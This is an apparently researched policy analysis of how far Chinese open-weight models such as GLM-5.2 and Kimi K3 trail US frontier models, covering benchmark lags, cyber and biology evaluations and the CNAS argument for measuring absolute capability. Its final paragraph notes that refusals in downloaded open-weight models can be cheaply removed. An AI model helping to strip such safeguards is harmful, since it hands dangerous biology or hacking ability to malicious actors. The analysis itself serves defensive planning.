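Estimates for a single model differ almost as much as estimates for different models, which suggests that the choice of tests matters more than the choice of model. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a US model six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01's two estimates for Kimi K3 differ by more than three months. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 argues are easy to train for.

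Private tests tend to give longer lags, which Epoch AI lists as a reason its own estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers train harder for the public ones. Another reason the estimate may be too short is that US companies don't always release their strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available to Anthropic's staff from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

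By extending trend lines on the Epoch index, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would match the US model Mythos Preview in December 2026, between eight and nine months after its announcement. That is longer than K3's lag of about five months because Mythos Preview was a large jump. The range for the two developers is 6.6 to 12.5 months, assuming both keep up their recent pace.

Governments have published much less about the newest Chinese models' biology ability than about the older models' general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the two institutes could run. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. These hacking results can't be converted into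 a biology lag. K3's biology scores come from Reflection AI, which compared it with other open-weight models but not with closed US ones.

### Does the lag matter, or the level?

*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for measuring what Chinese systems can already do instead of how many months they trail US models. A model that can run a cyberattack on its own is a threat whether or not a US model could run a better one. CNAS adds that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the US lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

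The argument is strong for the kinds of biology knowledge on which Chinese models have already passed human experts. DeepSeek's first R1 had apparently done so on text-only virology questions by April 2025. If expert-level answers are the level to worry about, it makes little difference to the risk whether US models reached it three months or eight months before Chinese models.

It is harder to apply where nobody knows the threshold, which test scores alone can't reveal. Studies of people using the models are better evidence of absolute ability, and their results are mixed. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in Reflection AI's small trial, most of the novices who used Kimi K3 still scored zero.

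The lag still helps show how much warning defenders have. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious actors being able to use it. US companies can restrict a new model's answers to dangerous biology questions, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals cheaply. If a closed US model is found to help novices with a dangerous task, the lag is roughly the time before a model with the same ability and no working safeguards is available to download. A lag of eight months would then give defenders about twice as long to prepare as a lag of four months, for example by tightening the screening of DNA orders.
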